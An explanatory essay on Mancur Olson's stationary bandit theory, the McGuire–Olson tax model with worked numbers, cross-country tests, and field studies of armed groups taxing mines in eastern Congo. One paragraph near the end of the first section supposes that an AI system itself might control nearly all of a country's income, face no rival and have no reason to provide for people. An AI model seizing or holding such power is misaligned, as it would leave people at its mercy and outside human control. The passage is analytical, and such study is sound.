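# Stationary Bandits and Encompassing Interests: Why Rulers Provide for Their Subjects, and Whether Controllers of AI Would

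## Olson's roving and stationary bandits

The stationary bandit is a model of government that Mancur Olson, an economist at the University of Maryland, set out in the early 1990s. The ruler in the model is a robber who settles in one territory, keeps other robbers out and collects his loot every year as taxes. Olson wanted to explain why someone strong enough to take everything would leave people something, and even build for them. Most rulers in history have left their subjects enough to live and work on, and many have kept the peace, judged disputes and laid roads. Olson argued that a robber who stays in one place gets richer by treating his subjects this way.

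### The monarchist and the warlord

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) traced the idea to a remark he had read as a student in Edward Banfield's 1958 study of a poor village in southern Italy. A monarchist villager told Banfield that monarchy was the best kind of government because the king owns the country and, like a householder, "when the wiring is wrong, he fixes it." The argument bothered Olson, who believed in democracy, but he could not deny that the owner of a country would have a reason to keep it productive.

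Olson found the rest of the answer years later, by chance, while reading James Sheridan's book on the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang. In the 1920s warlords controlled a large part of China. Each led an armed band, conquered some territory, appointed himself its lord, taxed the people heavily and pocketed much of the money. Feng stood out for how much he used his army against bandits and for defeating the fairly large force of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's domain apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits. This puzzled Olson, because a roving bandit robs a village and leaves, while a warlord robs the same village year after year with no better claim to its property.

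The story is slight evidence. Olson relied on one book about one warlord, and he qualified his own account with "apparently." He used the story to pose a puzzle, and his solution depends on its reasoning and on other cases.

### Why large groups do not agree on order

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a large group of rational, self-interested people will usually not act for a goal they all share, even if they all agree on the goal and the means. By this argument, we can't explain government with the more comforting idea that people set it up themselves because everyone gains from peace.

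Suppose a town of a thousand people would be safer with a night patrol. Anyone who joins loses sleep and risks injury, but gets only about a thousandth of the safety he produces. If the others patrol without him, he is safe anyway. Everyone has the same reason to stay home, so nobody patrols. Economists call a service like the patrol a public good. In 1965 Olson defined a public good as one that, if anyone in a group consumes it, cannot feasibly be withheld from the others in the group. The same good can be public for one group and private for another. A parade is a public good to people whose windows overlook the route, but a private one to people who can see it only by buying a seat in the stands. In the theory of rulers, the public goods that count are shared services that raise what everybody can produce. Order is the most important, followed by services such as courts, roads and schools.

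Olson argued that in a large organization nobody notices the loss of one contributor, so a citizen has no reason to keep contributing out of fear that others would quit too and the effort would collapse. His best evidence was that he could find no major state in modern history that had supported itself on voluntary contributions instead of taxes, even though governments provide indispensable services and can appeal to patriotism, ideology, religion and a common language.

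Small groups can escape the trap. Olson (2008) explains in *collective action*, a dictionary entry, that each member of a group of ten identical people gets a tenth of the benefit of acting for the group, while in a group of a million each gets a millionth. Hunter-gatherer bands have perhaps 50 to 100 people, including children, or a handful of families. Each family gets a good part of the benefit of peace and can see whether the others are cooperating and respond in kind. Anthropologists find that such bands normally keep order by consent, and many have no chief. Farming then raised populations far beyond the size at which this works.

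Olson concluded that no one has ever found a large society that obtained order through an agreement among its members. Some economic historians, including Yoram Barzel and Douglass North, disagree at least in part, and have explained the rise of certain governments partly through voluntary contracts. Olson found their work interesting but unconvincing on this point, though he allowed that small tribes can sometimes federate. One well-documented counterexample would disprove his claim about large societies, but not his account of rulers, which requires only that conquest has been a common way for governments to begin.

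### What a robber gains by settling

Without order, people produce little, because theft removes their reason to produce anything worth stealing. Imagine a village that could harvest 100 sacks of grain a year (the numbers here are invented). Bandits pass through each autumn and carry off whatever they find. The villagers soon grow only what they can hide or eat at once, and the harvest falls to 20 sacks, leaving the bandits little to steal. The bandits would all gain if they all showed restraint, but no band gains by holding back alone, because the next band will take what it leaves. They face the same problem as the townspeople who will not patrol.

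Now suppose one band drives off the others, stays, and takes 40 percent of each harvest and no more. The villagers plant again because they keep the rest. The harvest recovers to only 80 sacks, since the heavy tax still discourages some work. The band gets 32 sacks a year, more than the whole harvest under roving bandits, and the villagers keep 48.

The leader of this band now has reasons to protect the farmers and increase their harvests. He forbids murder and maiming because a dead farmer pays no tax. He protects savings from other thieves because a farmer who expects to keep his savings will buy an ox, which enlarges later harvests. If a ditch costing 5 sacks a year would add 20 to the harvest, he digs it because his share of the increase is 8, more than the ditch costs. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1998) turned this reasoning into a formal model of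 how much such a ruler takes and how much he spends on public goods.

Olson called this process "the first blessing of the invisible hand", borrowing Adam Smith's image for self-interest that ends up serving other people. The robber chief settles down for the sake of the loot, and the result is a government. He takes a title instead of calling himself a bandit, perhaps claims to rule by divine right, and encourages people to believe that their ancestors asked for his rule.

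Olson thought that most of recorded history fitted his theory. From Sargon's empire of Akkad to the France of Louis XVI, most people lived under autocrats who taxed them, and civilization still advanced a good deal. But he noted that many of the most remarkable advances came in places with less autocratic government, among them Athens, the Roman Republic, the north Italian cities, the seventeenth-century Netherlands and Britain after 1689. The historical record is therefore decent evidence that people do better under a stationary bandit than under anarchy, but poor evidence that they do better under one than under less autocratic government.

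Olson explains why victims prefer a settled robber and why a robber would like to settle, but he says much less about how one band wins the monopoly that every band would like. He offers part of an answer in a note that draws on the anthropologist Robert Carneiro: the earliest states arose mainly on farmland surrounded by deserts, mountains or coasts, where a conqueror could defend his borders and the people he defeated had nowhere else to farm.

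### The encompassing interest

Olson called the settled robber's motive an encompassing interest, meaning a stake in a society's total income large enough that its holder gains from raising that income. He had developed the idea for a different purpose in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), a book about how lobbies, unions and cartels accumulate in stable countries and slow their growth.

In *An Appreciation of the Tests and Criticisms*, a reply to Scandinavian reviewers of the book, Olson (1986) compared two equally selfish organizations. The members of the first receive 1 percent of the national income. If it spends money on making the country richer, it pays the whole cost and its members get about a hundredth of the gain, so the spending is worthwhile only if the country gains at least a hundred times the cost. It does better to lobby for a subsidy or fix prices, and it has a reason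 to continue until the country loses a hundred dollars or more for each dollar its members win. The members of the second organization have half of the country's earning capacity. They get half of any gain in national income and suffer half of any loss, so they will refuse a subsidy that costs the country two dollars for every dollar they receive. In *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed*, a popular summary of the book in *Resources*, Olson compared the narrow groups to wrestlers fighting over the contents of a china shop, who break more than they carry off.

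One of the reviewers had taken "encompassing" to mean having many members. Olson corrected him, explaining that it depends on the share of income-earning capacity. This definition lets the idea apply to kings as well as trade unions. A king is one man and may earn nothing in the market, but taxes give him a share of everyone's earnings. If he collects a third of any increase in his country's income, he receives a third of the benefit of every public good, so he will pay for many of them. A larger share would give him a stronger reason to provide them.

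Olson had warned in the book, however, that encompassing organizations would not always act for the good of their societies, and by 1986 he had a clearer idea why. A union of all workers benefits from high output across the economy, but its car workers want high wages for themselves and can press the leadership to get them. The economist Assar Lindbeck had given him an example from Sweden, where the national union federation supported government bailouts of shipbuilding, presumably to please its shipbuilding branch, even though the bailouts did not help Swedish labour as a whole. The same problem arises in regimes where the ruler's generals, governors and cousins each take their own cut. None of them individually has much reason to care about the country's total income, as a single owner would.

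### A rancher and his cattle

Olson thought it was misleading to call autocracies "predatory states", as some scholars of his day did. He compared the settled autocrat to a rancher who makes sure his cattle have protection and water, rather than to a wolf that preys on elk. He chose the comparison to show how much better off people are under a stationary bandit than under anarchy, and it works for that purpose.

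In Olson's comparison, the ruler is like a rancher who waters his cattle because of what he will get for them. The self-interest that leads a robber to settle and keep order, Olson wrote, also leads him to extract as much as he can. Olson therefore found a flaw in the monarchist's comparison of a king to the owner of a house. A homeowner owns one house among many, but an autocrat is in the position of someone who owns all the wealth in the country, including the people's capacity to work, and he charges a monopolist's price for its use. He raises taxes until a further rise would shrink the economy so much that he would collect less.

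The stationary bandit also never runs out of things to want. Olson mentions Versailles, the Taj Mahal and Imelda Marcos's three thousand pairs of shoes, but he thought autocrats' appetite for armies, prestige and more territory cost their subjects the most.

Olson did not extend his metaphor to cattle that yield nothing, but his article describes a similar human case. Hunter-gatherers produce so little beyond what they need to survive that a captive would not produce enough to justify guarding him. There was therefore little or no incentive to subjugate a neighbouring tribe or keep slaves. Olson cites a survey of ethnographic accounts in which slaves are virtually absent among the simplest peoples and rather common among more advanced farming ones. Where people yielded no surplus, nobody had a reason to become their stationary bandit. The foragers could manage without one because they fed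 themselves and kept their own peace.

Olson admitted that people rarely act from a single motive, and he called his assumption of pure self-interest a caricature. He kept it partly out of fairness, because he assumed democratic politicians were just as selfish. Some kings no doubt cared about their subjects, but he claimed that even a king who did not would have had a reason to keep them safe and productive.

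### What the theory needs

Olson did not write out his conditions as a list, but the argument depends on four of them.

1. The ruler takes a share of what is produced in his territory. If he lived on a fixed payment from abroad, a better harvest at home would be worth nothing to him.
2. Output depends on what his subjects do. They have to plant, save, invest and stay alive, and they do less of it if he takes too much or leaves them unprotected.
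3. He has a monopoly on taking. If rivals can rob the same people, whatever he leaves them goes to the rivals.
4. He expects to stay. A ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing whatever he can, and Olson considered such a man a roving bandit again, whatever his title.

The theory does not require the ruler to be kind or his subjects to have rights, which is why people have found it both reassuring and bleak.

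AI could make output independent of what subjects do. Suppose that AI systems, robots and other machines came to produce nearly all of a country's income. Whoever controlled them, whether a state, a company, a small group or an AI system itself, might take a large share of that income, face no rival and expect to stay indefinitely. Such a controller would have as encompassing an interest in total income as any king had, but would raise it by building power stations and computer chips. Schools and safe streets would add little or nothing to it. Olson's reason for providing for people would be gone, and unlike the foragers, most people today could not feed themselves if the controller left them alone. Whether they still received anything would depend on whatever other reasons rulers have had to look after people whose work they did not need.

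## How a ruler's share of income sets taxes and public goods

In an article first published in 1996, McGuire and Olson used a small model to calculate how much a settled robber will take from his subjects each year and how much he will spend on them, which Olson's reasoning about bandits does not determine. Both amounts depend on the ruler's share of the country's income. They ran the same calculation for governments that answer to a majority of voters, and proved that a majority earning its living in the market takes less than an autocrat.

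### The autocrat's two decisions

In the model, Y is the country's total yearly income, and G is the amount of public goods, measured by the income spent on them. A single tax rate, t, applies to all income. Y rises with G because order, courts and roads make work more productive. Y falls as t rises because people work and invest less when they keep less of what they earn. Economists call this lost output the deadweight loss of the tax.

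An autocrat collects tY, pays for G out of it and keeps the remainder. He picks t and G to make this as large as he can:

tY − G

The expression does not include the income the ruler's subjects keep, (1 − t)Y, so he cares whether they are rich or poor only because he taxes their income.

Consider the tax rate first, with G fixed. If he raises the rate slightly, he gains because the higher rate applies to all of Y. He also loses, because Y shrinks and he was collecting a share t of the part that has gone. Let dY/dt stand for the change in income per unit rise in the tax rate, which is a negative number. He goes on raising the rate until the gain and the loss cancel:

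Y + t × (dY/dt) = 0

His revenue peaks at this point. Olson found the idea in the work of the economist Joseph Schumpeter and of the North African scholar Ibn Khaldun, who wrote centuries before Schumpeter. Olson thought that the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain had collected all the tax they could, and that the Roman Empire had eventually pushed its rates to the peak or past it, but he gave no figures. A king with bad roads and collectors who steal may collect all he can and still be well short of the peak.

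Now fix the tax rate and vary G. One more unit of public goods costs the autocrat 1. It raises the country's income by dY/dG, and he receives a share t of that. He keeps adding units as long as his share of the increase is more than 1, and he stops when

dY/dG = 1/t

Under the reciprocal rule, an autocrat who takes a third of all income stops spending on public goods when the last unit he spends adds 3 to the country's income. He will refuse to dig a canal that costs 1 and would add 2.5, because his third of the gain is only 0.83. His subjects would have gained from the canal even if they had paid for all of it themselves.

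### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and describe no real country. Suppose that

Y = 20(1 − t)√G

Azfar and McGuire used the same formula in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, but without the 20, which is included here only to give convenient numbers. Because of the square root, each further unit of public goods adds less income than the one before. With no public goods, income is zero, which is an extreme version of Olson's anarchy.

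When G is 6.25, its square root is 2.5 and income is 50(1 − t). At a tax rate of 40 percent, income is 30 and the autocrat collects 12. At 60 percent, income is 20 and he again collects 12. At 50 percent, income is 25 and he collects 12.5, the most he can get. His best rate is 50 percent at every level of G, because his revenue is proportional to t(1 − t), which is largest when t is one-half.

At that rate, the reciprocal rule implies that he stops building when the last unit adds 2 to income, which happens at a G of 6.25. If he cut G by one unit, income would fall by about 2.09, so he would lose 1.04 in tax to save 1. If he added a unit, income would rise by about 1.93, and he would get back only 0.96 in tax. So he collects 12.5, spends 6.25 on public goods and keeps 6.25, and his subjects keep 12.5.

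A government of all the citizens, by contrast, would tax just enough to pay for public goods, because taxing citizens only to hand the money back would discourage work. This means G = tY. Putting this into the formula for income gives √G = 20t(1 − t), and the citizens keep 400t(1 − t)³ after tax. That amount is largest when t is one-quarter. G is then about 14.1, total income is 56.25, and the citizens keep about 42.2.

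The citizens' government raises more money at 25 percent (14.1) than the autocrat does at 50 percent (12.5), because it taxes a much larger economy. It still builds less than would be ideal. If taxes discouraged nobody, which no real government can achieve, the citizens would keep building until the last unit added just 1 to income, which would take G to 100 and income to 200.

The sizes of these gaps depend on the formulas used here, which are the square root and the simple way taxes reduce output. The direction of the difference depends less on that choice. Azfar and McGuire state that in this kind of model a consensual democracy always sets a lower tax rate than an autocrat and usually provides more public goods.

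### Rulers who also earn a living

Most governments are neither one man nor everybody. Suppose a majority rules, and its members earn a share F of the country's market income. They pay the same tax as everyone else, but they control the revenue and can transfer to themselves whatever they don't spend on public goods. Their total income is

F(1 − t)Y + tY − G

The majority's share of any rise in income is therefore s = t + (1 − t)F. For the autocrat, F is zero, so s equals t. At the same tax rate, the majority has a larger stake than the autocrat, because its members lose wages as well as tax revenue when the economy shrinks.

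In Olson's simplest example, an autocrat collects the most revenue at a tax rate of one-third, where his last dollar of tax reduces national income by three dollars. He bears a third of that loss, or one dollar, so he just breaks even. If a majority that earns a third of market income chose the same rate, the last dollar of tax would cost its members two dollars, one in lost revenue and one in lost earnings, so they would do better with a lower rate.

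The same thing happens in the worked example. Raising the rate a little takes money from the people outside the majority, who earn (1 − F) of all income, but it also shrinks the economy, and the majority bears a share s of that loss. The two effects balance when the outsiders keep exactly half of total income. If F is zero, the tax rate is one-half, as before. If F is one-quarter, the outsiders earn three-quarters of income, so the majority leaves them two-thirds of their earnings and the rate falls to one-third. If F is one-third, the rate falls to one-quarter.

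| Who rules (illustration) | Tax rate | Public goods | Total income | Rulers transfer to themselves | People keep after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrat, F = 0 | 1/2 | 6.25 | 25 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| Majority, F = 1/4 | 1/3 | 11.1 | 44.4 | 3.7 | 29.6 |
| Majority, F = 1/3 or more | 1/4 | 14.1 | 56.25 | 0 | 42.2 |

At F = 1/3 the majority's preferred tax rate has fallen to the rate that just pays for public goods, so it has nothing left to transfer to itself. One more percentage point of tax would take about 0.375 from the outsiders, but it would also shrink total income by 0.75, and the majority would bear half of that loss, or 0.375. A majority with a larger F would lose from the increase. It would like to cut taxes even further, but then it could not pay for the roads and courts that raise its own earnings. So every majority above the threshold chooses the same taxes and public goods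 as a government of all the citizens would.

McGuire and Olson call such a ruling group a super-encompassing interest. They proved that it redistributes nothing and provides an ideal level of public goods, given the damage that taxes do. The minority gets this treatment even without votes or allies in government. Its members pay the same tax rate as the majority and use the same roads, because exploiting them would cost the majority more than it brought in.

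The threshold of one-third is specific to this example. If public goods raised output less, with income rising only as the fourth root of G, the threshold would be three-sevenths. F is a share of earnings, not of population, so a majority whose members lost their wages would lose their reason for restraint even if they kept their votes.

Olson applied the same arithmetic to majorities and to smaller groups. In one of his examples, a majority that earns three-fifths of national income takes another fifth from other people, which raises its share to four-fifths. It stops when the last dollar it takes reduces national income by $1.25. A typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's earning capacity, so it will accept losses to everyone else a hundred times as large as its own gain. Small parties in countries with proportional representation have the same incentive. Olson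 concluded that it would be wrong to expect democracies always to redistribute less than dictatorships, since lobbies and small parties often decide what a democracy does.

In a working-paper version of their article, McGuire and Olson treated every real government as a weighted mixture of pure autocracy and consensual democracy. This lets the model describe almost any country but makes it harder to test, because the weights can't be observed directly.

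### Two governments over the same people

All of these calculations assume that the ruler or ruling group has a monopoly on taxing. If two autocrats tax the same people, each ignores the damage that his taxes do to the other's revenue. In the worked example, each would set a rate of one-third, for a combined rate of two-thirds. Neither would want more public goods beyond the point where the last unit added 3 to income, because he gets only a third of the increase. Income would fall from 25 under a single autocrat to about 7.4. The two autocrats would clear about 3.7 between them instead of 6.25, and their subjects would keep about 2.5 instead of 12.5. Azfar and McGuire argue more generally that competing warlords and their subjects would all gain if the warlords merged into one autocracy.

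Azfar and McGuire were more interested in cases where the two governments are of different kinds. Some policymakers had proposed protecting minorities from a predatory central government by giving them elected local governments with their own powers to tax and spend. Azfar and McGuire proved that, in their model, a local democracy would do nothing to make up the shortage of public goods left by the autocrat at the centre.

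In the worked example, the people of a province already pay the autocrat's 50 percent tax. Suppose their elected local government adds one percentage point and spends all of it on public goods. G rises from 6.25 to about 6.5, but the higher tax discourages enough work that total income falls from 25 to about 24.98. The people keep 49 percent of that, or 12.24, down from 12.5. The local government would rather cut the autocrat's tax, even if that meant fewer public goods, but it cannot lower a tax that the autocrat sets, so it leaves its own powers unused.

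An autocrat can also displace a democracy that already governs a province by taxing the province too. He always gains by adding his own tax. The democracy then cuts its taxes and spending to protect its citizens, and the autocrat raises his tax further, until the democracy voluntarily shuts down. Azfar and McGuire called this a "Gresham's Law", after the old rule that bad money drives out good. They concluded that minorities need more say in the central government, since local powers would not help them.

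Azfar and McGuire proved their result in a model rather than observing it. The proof covers only peaceful competition and treats the two governments' public goods as interchangeable. They acknowledge that a local government could help if it were much better than the centre at producing some public good, which may often be true of village schools or irrigation. Readers had suggested China as a test, because more democratic provincial bodies seemed to be emerging there under a less democratic centre. Azfar and McGuire thought their model could not easily handle this case, partly because it was unclear what either level of Chinese government was trying to achieve.

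### What the model leaves out

McGuire and Olson's model is static. Income and public goods are yearly flows, and the model includes no farms, factories or savings that a ruler could seize all at once. Azfar and McGuire say that leaving these out amounts to assuming either that there is no capital or that the ruler looks ahead indefinitely. A ruler who expects to lose power next year would not behave like the autocrat in the example.

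One attempt to add time to McGuire and Olson's model appears in an online appendix to Kammas and Sarantides's *Do dictatorships redistribute more?* (2019), a statistical comparison of dictatorships and democracies. In their version, households save and firms use capital, so this year's taxes affect next year's income. The ruler puts a weight F on citizens' consumption and a weight of 1 − F on the revenue he keeps. As F rises, the tax rate falls and a larger part of the revenue goes into public services that help production. McGuire and Olson's main results therefore still hold when households save. But in the original model F represents income that the ruling group actually earns, while in the appendix it represents how much the ruler cares about citizens' consumption. Kammas and Sarantides call this way of describing rulers "essentially ad hoc".

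The model also includes only productive public goods. Azfar and McGuire acknowledge that people value many public goods for their own sake, and say they left these out because other economists had studied them thoroughly. The omission matters for a theory of autocrats because a revenue-maximizing ruler will pave the road from the farms to the port, but he will not build a park or care for people too old to work unless doing so adds to the income he taxes.

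The assumption that the autocrat maximizes revenue is doubtful. Olson thought his results would probably hold under richer assumptions than pure self-interest, and he may have been right about tax rates. But rulers also want to stay in office, and an autocrat who spends money on generals, priests or pensioners for that purpose is not choosing t and G to maximize tY − G.

### Do autocrats tax more?

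The model predicts that an autocrat takes a larger percentage of income than a majority does. In *An Olsonian puzzle*, the economist Eli Dourado compared government spending with an index of democracy in 162 countries and found the opposite, that more democratic countries had larger public sectors. He estimated that in a country of average wealth, a completely autocratic government would spend about 24.5 percent of national income and a completely democratic one about 37.5 percent. The pattern held when he used tax burdens instead of spending and when he controlled for income per head.

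An autocrat who taxed at the revenue-maximizing rate should stand out in Dourado's data, because Dourado measured spending as a percentage of national income, and in the model tax revenue as a percentage of income is the tax rate t. Kammas and Sarantides observe correctly, as the worked example shows, that a higher tax rate need not bring in more revenue, because it shrinks the economy. But a smaller economy does not lower revenue as a percentage of income.

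Olson's remark about lobbies is a better reply. If narrow interests run many real democracies, their taxes may be high for reasons that have nothing to do with an encompassing majority. But then no figures on total taxes could refute the theory. Testing it would require measuring how encompassing each government's interest is, which Dourado's index of democracy does not do.

Much of what autocrats take may also never appear in tax statistics. Olson had assumed for simplicity that the autocrat gets all his receipts as explicit taxes, but he noted that Stalin's implicit taxation took a larger share of national output for the state's own purposes than any other regime had managed. A dictator who gives his cousin a monopoly also takes income from the public without collecting a tax. Kammas and Sarantides found that dictatorships put more obstacles in the way of new businesses and, less consistently,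 regulated credit more. Both practices create favours for a ruler to give away. This makes hidden extraction plausible, but does not show that it is large enough to close a gap of 13 percentage points.

Democracies may also tax heavily because voters want things that the model leaves out, such as hospitals and old-age care. If a majority willingly pays high taxes for services it values, the size of the budget is a poor guide to how much the rulers are taking from everyone else.

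Dourado compared different countries, and democracies differ from dictatorships in many ways besides their form of government. Kammas and Sarantides compared the same countries before and after they changed regime, using data for 146 countries between 1960 and 2010, and found no reliable difference in tax revenue between dictatorship and democracy. The earlier studies they survey disagree. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, using 128 countries over the same half-century, found that democracy raised tax revenue, while Casey Mulligan and colleagues and Paola Profeta and colleagues found no clear link. Democracy may therefore explain less of the gap Dourado found than it first appears. But none of these studies found that autocrats collect more, so tax totals still do not support the prediction he set out to test.

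Kammas and Sarantides found that dictatorships redistribute more than democracies. They measured redistribution in each country as the Gini coefficient before taxes and cash transfers minus the coefficient after them. The coefficient is 0 when everybody has the same income and 100 when one person has all of it. Redistribution averaged about 5.2 points across the sample and was 1.3 to 2.5 points higher under dictatorship, depending on which of three published classifications of regimes they used. The result held when they dropped the least certain data, and when they dropped the countries of sub-Saharan Africa or the former Soviet bloc, but the gap between regimes fell to about 1 point or less when they removed outlying countries. The database they used fills many gaps with estimates, which are weakest for poorer countries.

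This result only looks like what McGuire and Olson proved, because the two pairs of economists mean different things by redistribution. In the model, it is money the ruler takes from his subjects for himself, while in the panel study it is money that narrows the gap between rich and poor. A ruler who spent his revenue on palaces would not narrow that gap. Kammas and Sarantides infer that much of the extra redistribution consisted of old-age pensions, which tend to reach poorer people, although they acknowledge that they cannot tell from national data who received the transfers. An autocrat who maximized only tY − G would not pay those pensions. If the finding is sound, it counts against the assumption that rulers care only about revenue.

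The make-up of government spending fits the theory better. Dictatorships spent less on health and education than democracies did, by 0.7 to 1.1 percent of national income, when the sample average was 5.4 percent. They spent more on cash transfers to households and non-profit bodies, but this result came from only 80 countries and was too weak to count under one of the three classifications. Dictatorships also had 8 to 17 more infant deaths per thousand births, and fewer children in school. Schooling and health raise output, so this is roughly what one would expect if democratic governments had a more encompassing interest in the economy.

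Kammas and Sarantides interpret the results this way, but they did not measure F, the share of income that the ruling group earns. Selectorate theory, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, predicts the same pattern without F. A ruler who depends on a few backers can reward each of them with cash or licences, but one who needs millions of votes cannot afford that and finds it cheaper to provide schools that everyone can use. The panel data are consistent with both explanations.

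Their case studies tend to support the explanation that autocrats need backers. In Spain the Catholic Church, a core supporter of Franco's regime, ran fee-paying schools, mostly for better-off children, and blocked the expansion of mass education. Under Franco, spending on schools stayed low while spending on public pensions rose substantially. In Greece an elected government extended compulsory schooling to nine years in 1964, the colonels who seized power in 1967 cut it back to six, and the restored democracy returned it to nine. A revenue-maximizing autocrat who expected to rule for a long time should have wanted more educated taxpayers, whatever the Church or the colonels' supporters preferred.

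Among autocracies, those with more institutionalized ruling parties generally redistribute more, according to *Why autocrats redistribute income and wealth*, an article on the political science blog The Loop. The exception is regimes that hold multiparty elections whose results are never in doubt. Closed autocracies with strong parties redistribute even though they have no elections to win, which the article describes as theoretically unexpected. McGuire and Olson's autocrat, who has no party and needs nobody's support, would have no reason to redistribute.

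## Armed groups and gangs that settle and tax

Armed groups resemble Olson's bandits more closely than the dictators studied through national statistics do. A warlord in a remote valley has no ruling party to reward, and he can decide village by village whether to rob people once or stay and tax them. If Olson was right, the warlord should stay where there is something worth taxing and protect it. Economists have tested this most thoroughly in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the central government lost control of large areas in the 1990s and 132 armed groups were active in 2017.

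Some of these groups look much like governments. One of them, the Nduma Defense of Congo-Renouvelé, had 2,377 fighters and administrators in 2017 and controlled 108 villages. It took a census in each village to collect a monthly poll tax, issued mining permits and charged businesses a 10 percent tax on turnover, a rate it set to compete with the Congolese state's. It had an anthem, and it punished theft and sexual offences as well as tax evasion and spying.

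### Bulky coltan and hidden gold

In *On the Origins of the State* (2018), a manuscript later published in the *Journal of Political Economy* (2020), Sánchez de la Sierra asked what makes armed groups settle like this. No government had kept records, so he collected his own. Ten surveyors reconstructed the history since 1995 of 239 villages in North and South Kivu and the 411 mines attached to them. They spent a week in each village, where they trained elders and people from the mining trade to piece together the village's past, privately interviewed six to eight randomly chosen households, and spent the last day comparing the two accounts.

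Of the region's two main minerals, coltan is easier to tax than gold. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky. A miner digs about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry it out on foot in bags of up to 75 kilograms, so an armed man at a roadblock can inspect every sack and take a share. A gold miner finds between one and ten grams a day, which he can hide in his clothes or swallow, so the armed man will miss most of the gold.

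Both minerals then became more valuable for reasons unrelated to Congo's armed groups. In 2000, Sony's plans for a new PlayStation set off a rush for coltan, and the price went from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose steeply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe investment, and by 2012 it was up to six times its level before the rise. Economists call an outside change like this a natural experiment because it affects some places and not others, much as a researcher would treat one group and not another.

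Sánchez de la Sierra estimated an equation of this form for each place and year:

outcome = place + year + c × (coltan there) × log(coltan price) + g × (gold there) × log(gold price)

The place term accounts for anything permanent about a location, such as its remoteness, and the year term accounts for anything that affected the whole region, such as a war. So c and g measure how much more the outcome changed in coltan or gold places than elsewhere when the price moved. He used American prices because armed groups could influence local prices and villagers' memories of them were unreliable.

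The table gives his estimates in percentage points for a price increase to about 2.7 times the original level, which is one unit on the logarithmic scale. A sixfold rise implies effects about 1.8 times as large.

| Chance that in a given year... | Coltan price rises | Gold price rises |
|---|---|---|
| someone attacks the village or its mines | +20 | −6 (unclear) |
| a group taxes output leaving the mine | +6 | −4 (unclear) |
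| a group charges miners a fee to enter | +1 (unclear) | +4 (weak) |
| a group holds a monopoly of violence at the mine | +7 | +5 (unclear) |
| a group provides security at the mine | +6 | +5 (unclear) |
| a group holds a monopoly of violence in the village | +4 (unclear) | +12 |
| a group provides security in the village | +2 (unclear) | +15 |

When the price of coltan rose, armed groups fought over the mines, and the winners settled there, set up customs posts and guarded the miners. This happened mainly at mines near airstrips, from which traders flew the ore out. When the price of gold rose, groups settled mainly in the villages where miners' families lived and spent the money from mining, often many hours' walk from the mine. They couldn't tax the gold itself, so they sold permits to work and taxed what people bought.

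The contrast at the mines is weaker than this account suggests. The estimate for settling at a gold mine is 5 points, close to coltan's 7, but less precise. The two minerals differ more clearly in customs posts and villages. The coltan rush also happened during the Second Congo War, when militias and foreign-backed groups were in charge. Many of the men who settled in gold villages after 2006 were Congolese army soldiers running private protection rackets, and the effect of gold was weaker when Sánchez de la Sierra left the army out. Some of the difference between the minerals may therefore come from differences between the armed groups.

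Even so, the study adds to Olson's theory. Olson wrote as if a robber who holds a territory automatically gets a share of what people produce there, but the robber gets a share only of what he can find. By the reciprocal rule, if a group can collect only a fiftieth of the gold from a mine, an extra guard there has to add fifty times his cost to the mine's output before the group gains by hiring him. The group's share can be much larger in the village, where people spend the same gold on food, beer and cattle.

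The kind of tax a group could collect also affected how much administration it built. A higher gold price led groups to tax food markets and set up offices to collect the money. In villages near coltan mines, however, each 2.7-fold rise in the coltan price made groups about 5 percentage points less likely to run a tax office or a court, and about 8 points less likely when Sánchez de la Sierra compared each armed organization only with itself. He calls this an "administration resource curse." A group with easy income from a roadblock had less use for officials who could assess a farmer's harvest or settle a dispute between traders, much as oil revenue may reduce a government's need for tax collectors.

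### Were villagers better off?

Olson compared life under a stationary bandit with life under roving bandits. The comparison for a Congolese household is slightly different, because the alternative to an armed group was often a village run by its customary chief. The chiefs belong in the comparison because a village of this size might be able to keep order itself, as Olson's hunter-gatherers did.

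Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by how many cattle a household acquired, how many weddings the village celebrated, and how many people moved in, since people remember these events well. Weddings are a reasonable sign of prosperity there because grooms pay a bride price. He combined the three measures into an index. The index was 0.24 standard deviations higher in years when a militia controlled a village than in years when no group did, and 0.32 higher under Congolese army units. It was slightly lower under groups from outside the area, many of them with ties to Rwanda, but that difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

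Because armed groups may choose villages that are already getting richer, the study also used the 2003 peace agreement, under which the major groups agreed to withdraw. Villages that a militia had controlled in 2002 lost their stationary bandit because of decisions made far away. By this method, control by a militia raised the index by 0.71 standard deviations, while control by the largest outside group had no clear effect.

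Almost all of the gain in the second estimate came from people moving in. The effect on cattle was 0.01, and the effect on weddings was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. People may well have moved to militia villages because those villages were safer, which would be a benefit, but the result is poor evidence that militias made anyone richer. The withdrawal of the armed groups also coincided with the end of a war that affected some villages more than others.

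Sánchez de la Sierra attributes the difference between groups to their goals. His model allows a group to care about the population as well as its own revenue, and he expects groups that grew out of the population to care more. His survey only partly supports this. In North Kivu, households regarded village militias as legitimate in 75 percent of the episodes when one was in control, and the army in 69 percent. For regional militias the figure was 20 percent, close to the 17 percent for outside groups. But the regional militias produced the gain in welfare. The village militias had no clear effect, and he suggests they were too weak to protect anybody. Villages seem to have needed a protector strong enough to keep others out, whether or not people approved of it.

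The state functions in the study are security, taxes, tax offices, courts and monopolies of violence. Its outcomes do not include schools, clinics or roads. Groups regulated local businesses or created markets in about 6 percent of episodes, and ran propaganda campaigns in 41 percent.

The theory gives a reason to expect little schooling from these groups. Henn, Marchais and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, followed 249 episodes of control by 41 armed groups in 106 North Kivu villages, and found that an episode lasted four years on average. A guard at the mine raises output this month, but a school raises it only when its pupils start work, perhaps ten years later, when someone else would probably be collecting the tax. Congo is therefore poor evidence either way on whether stationary bandits invest in people, since hardly any of these groups had time to try.

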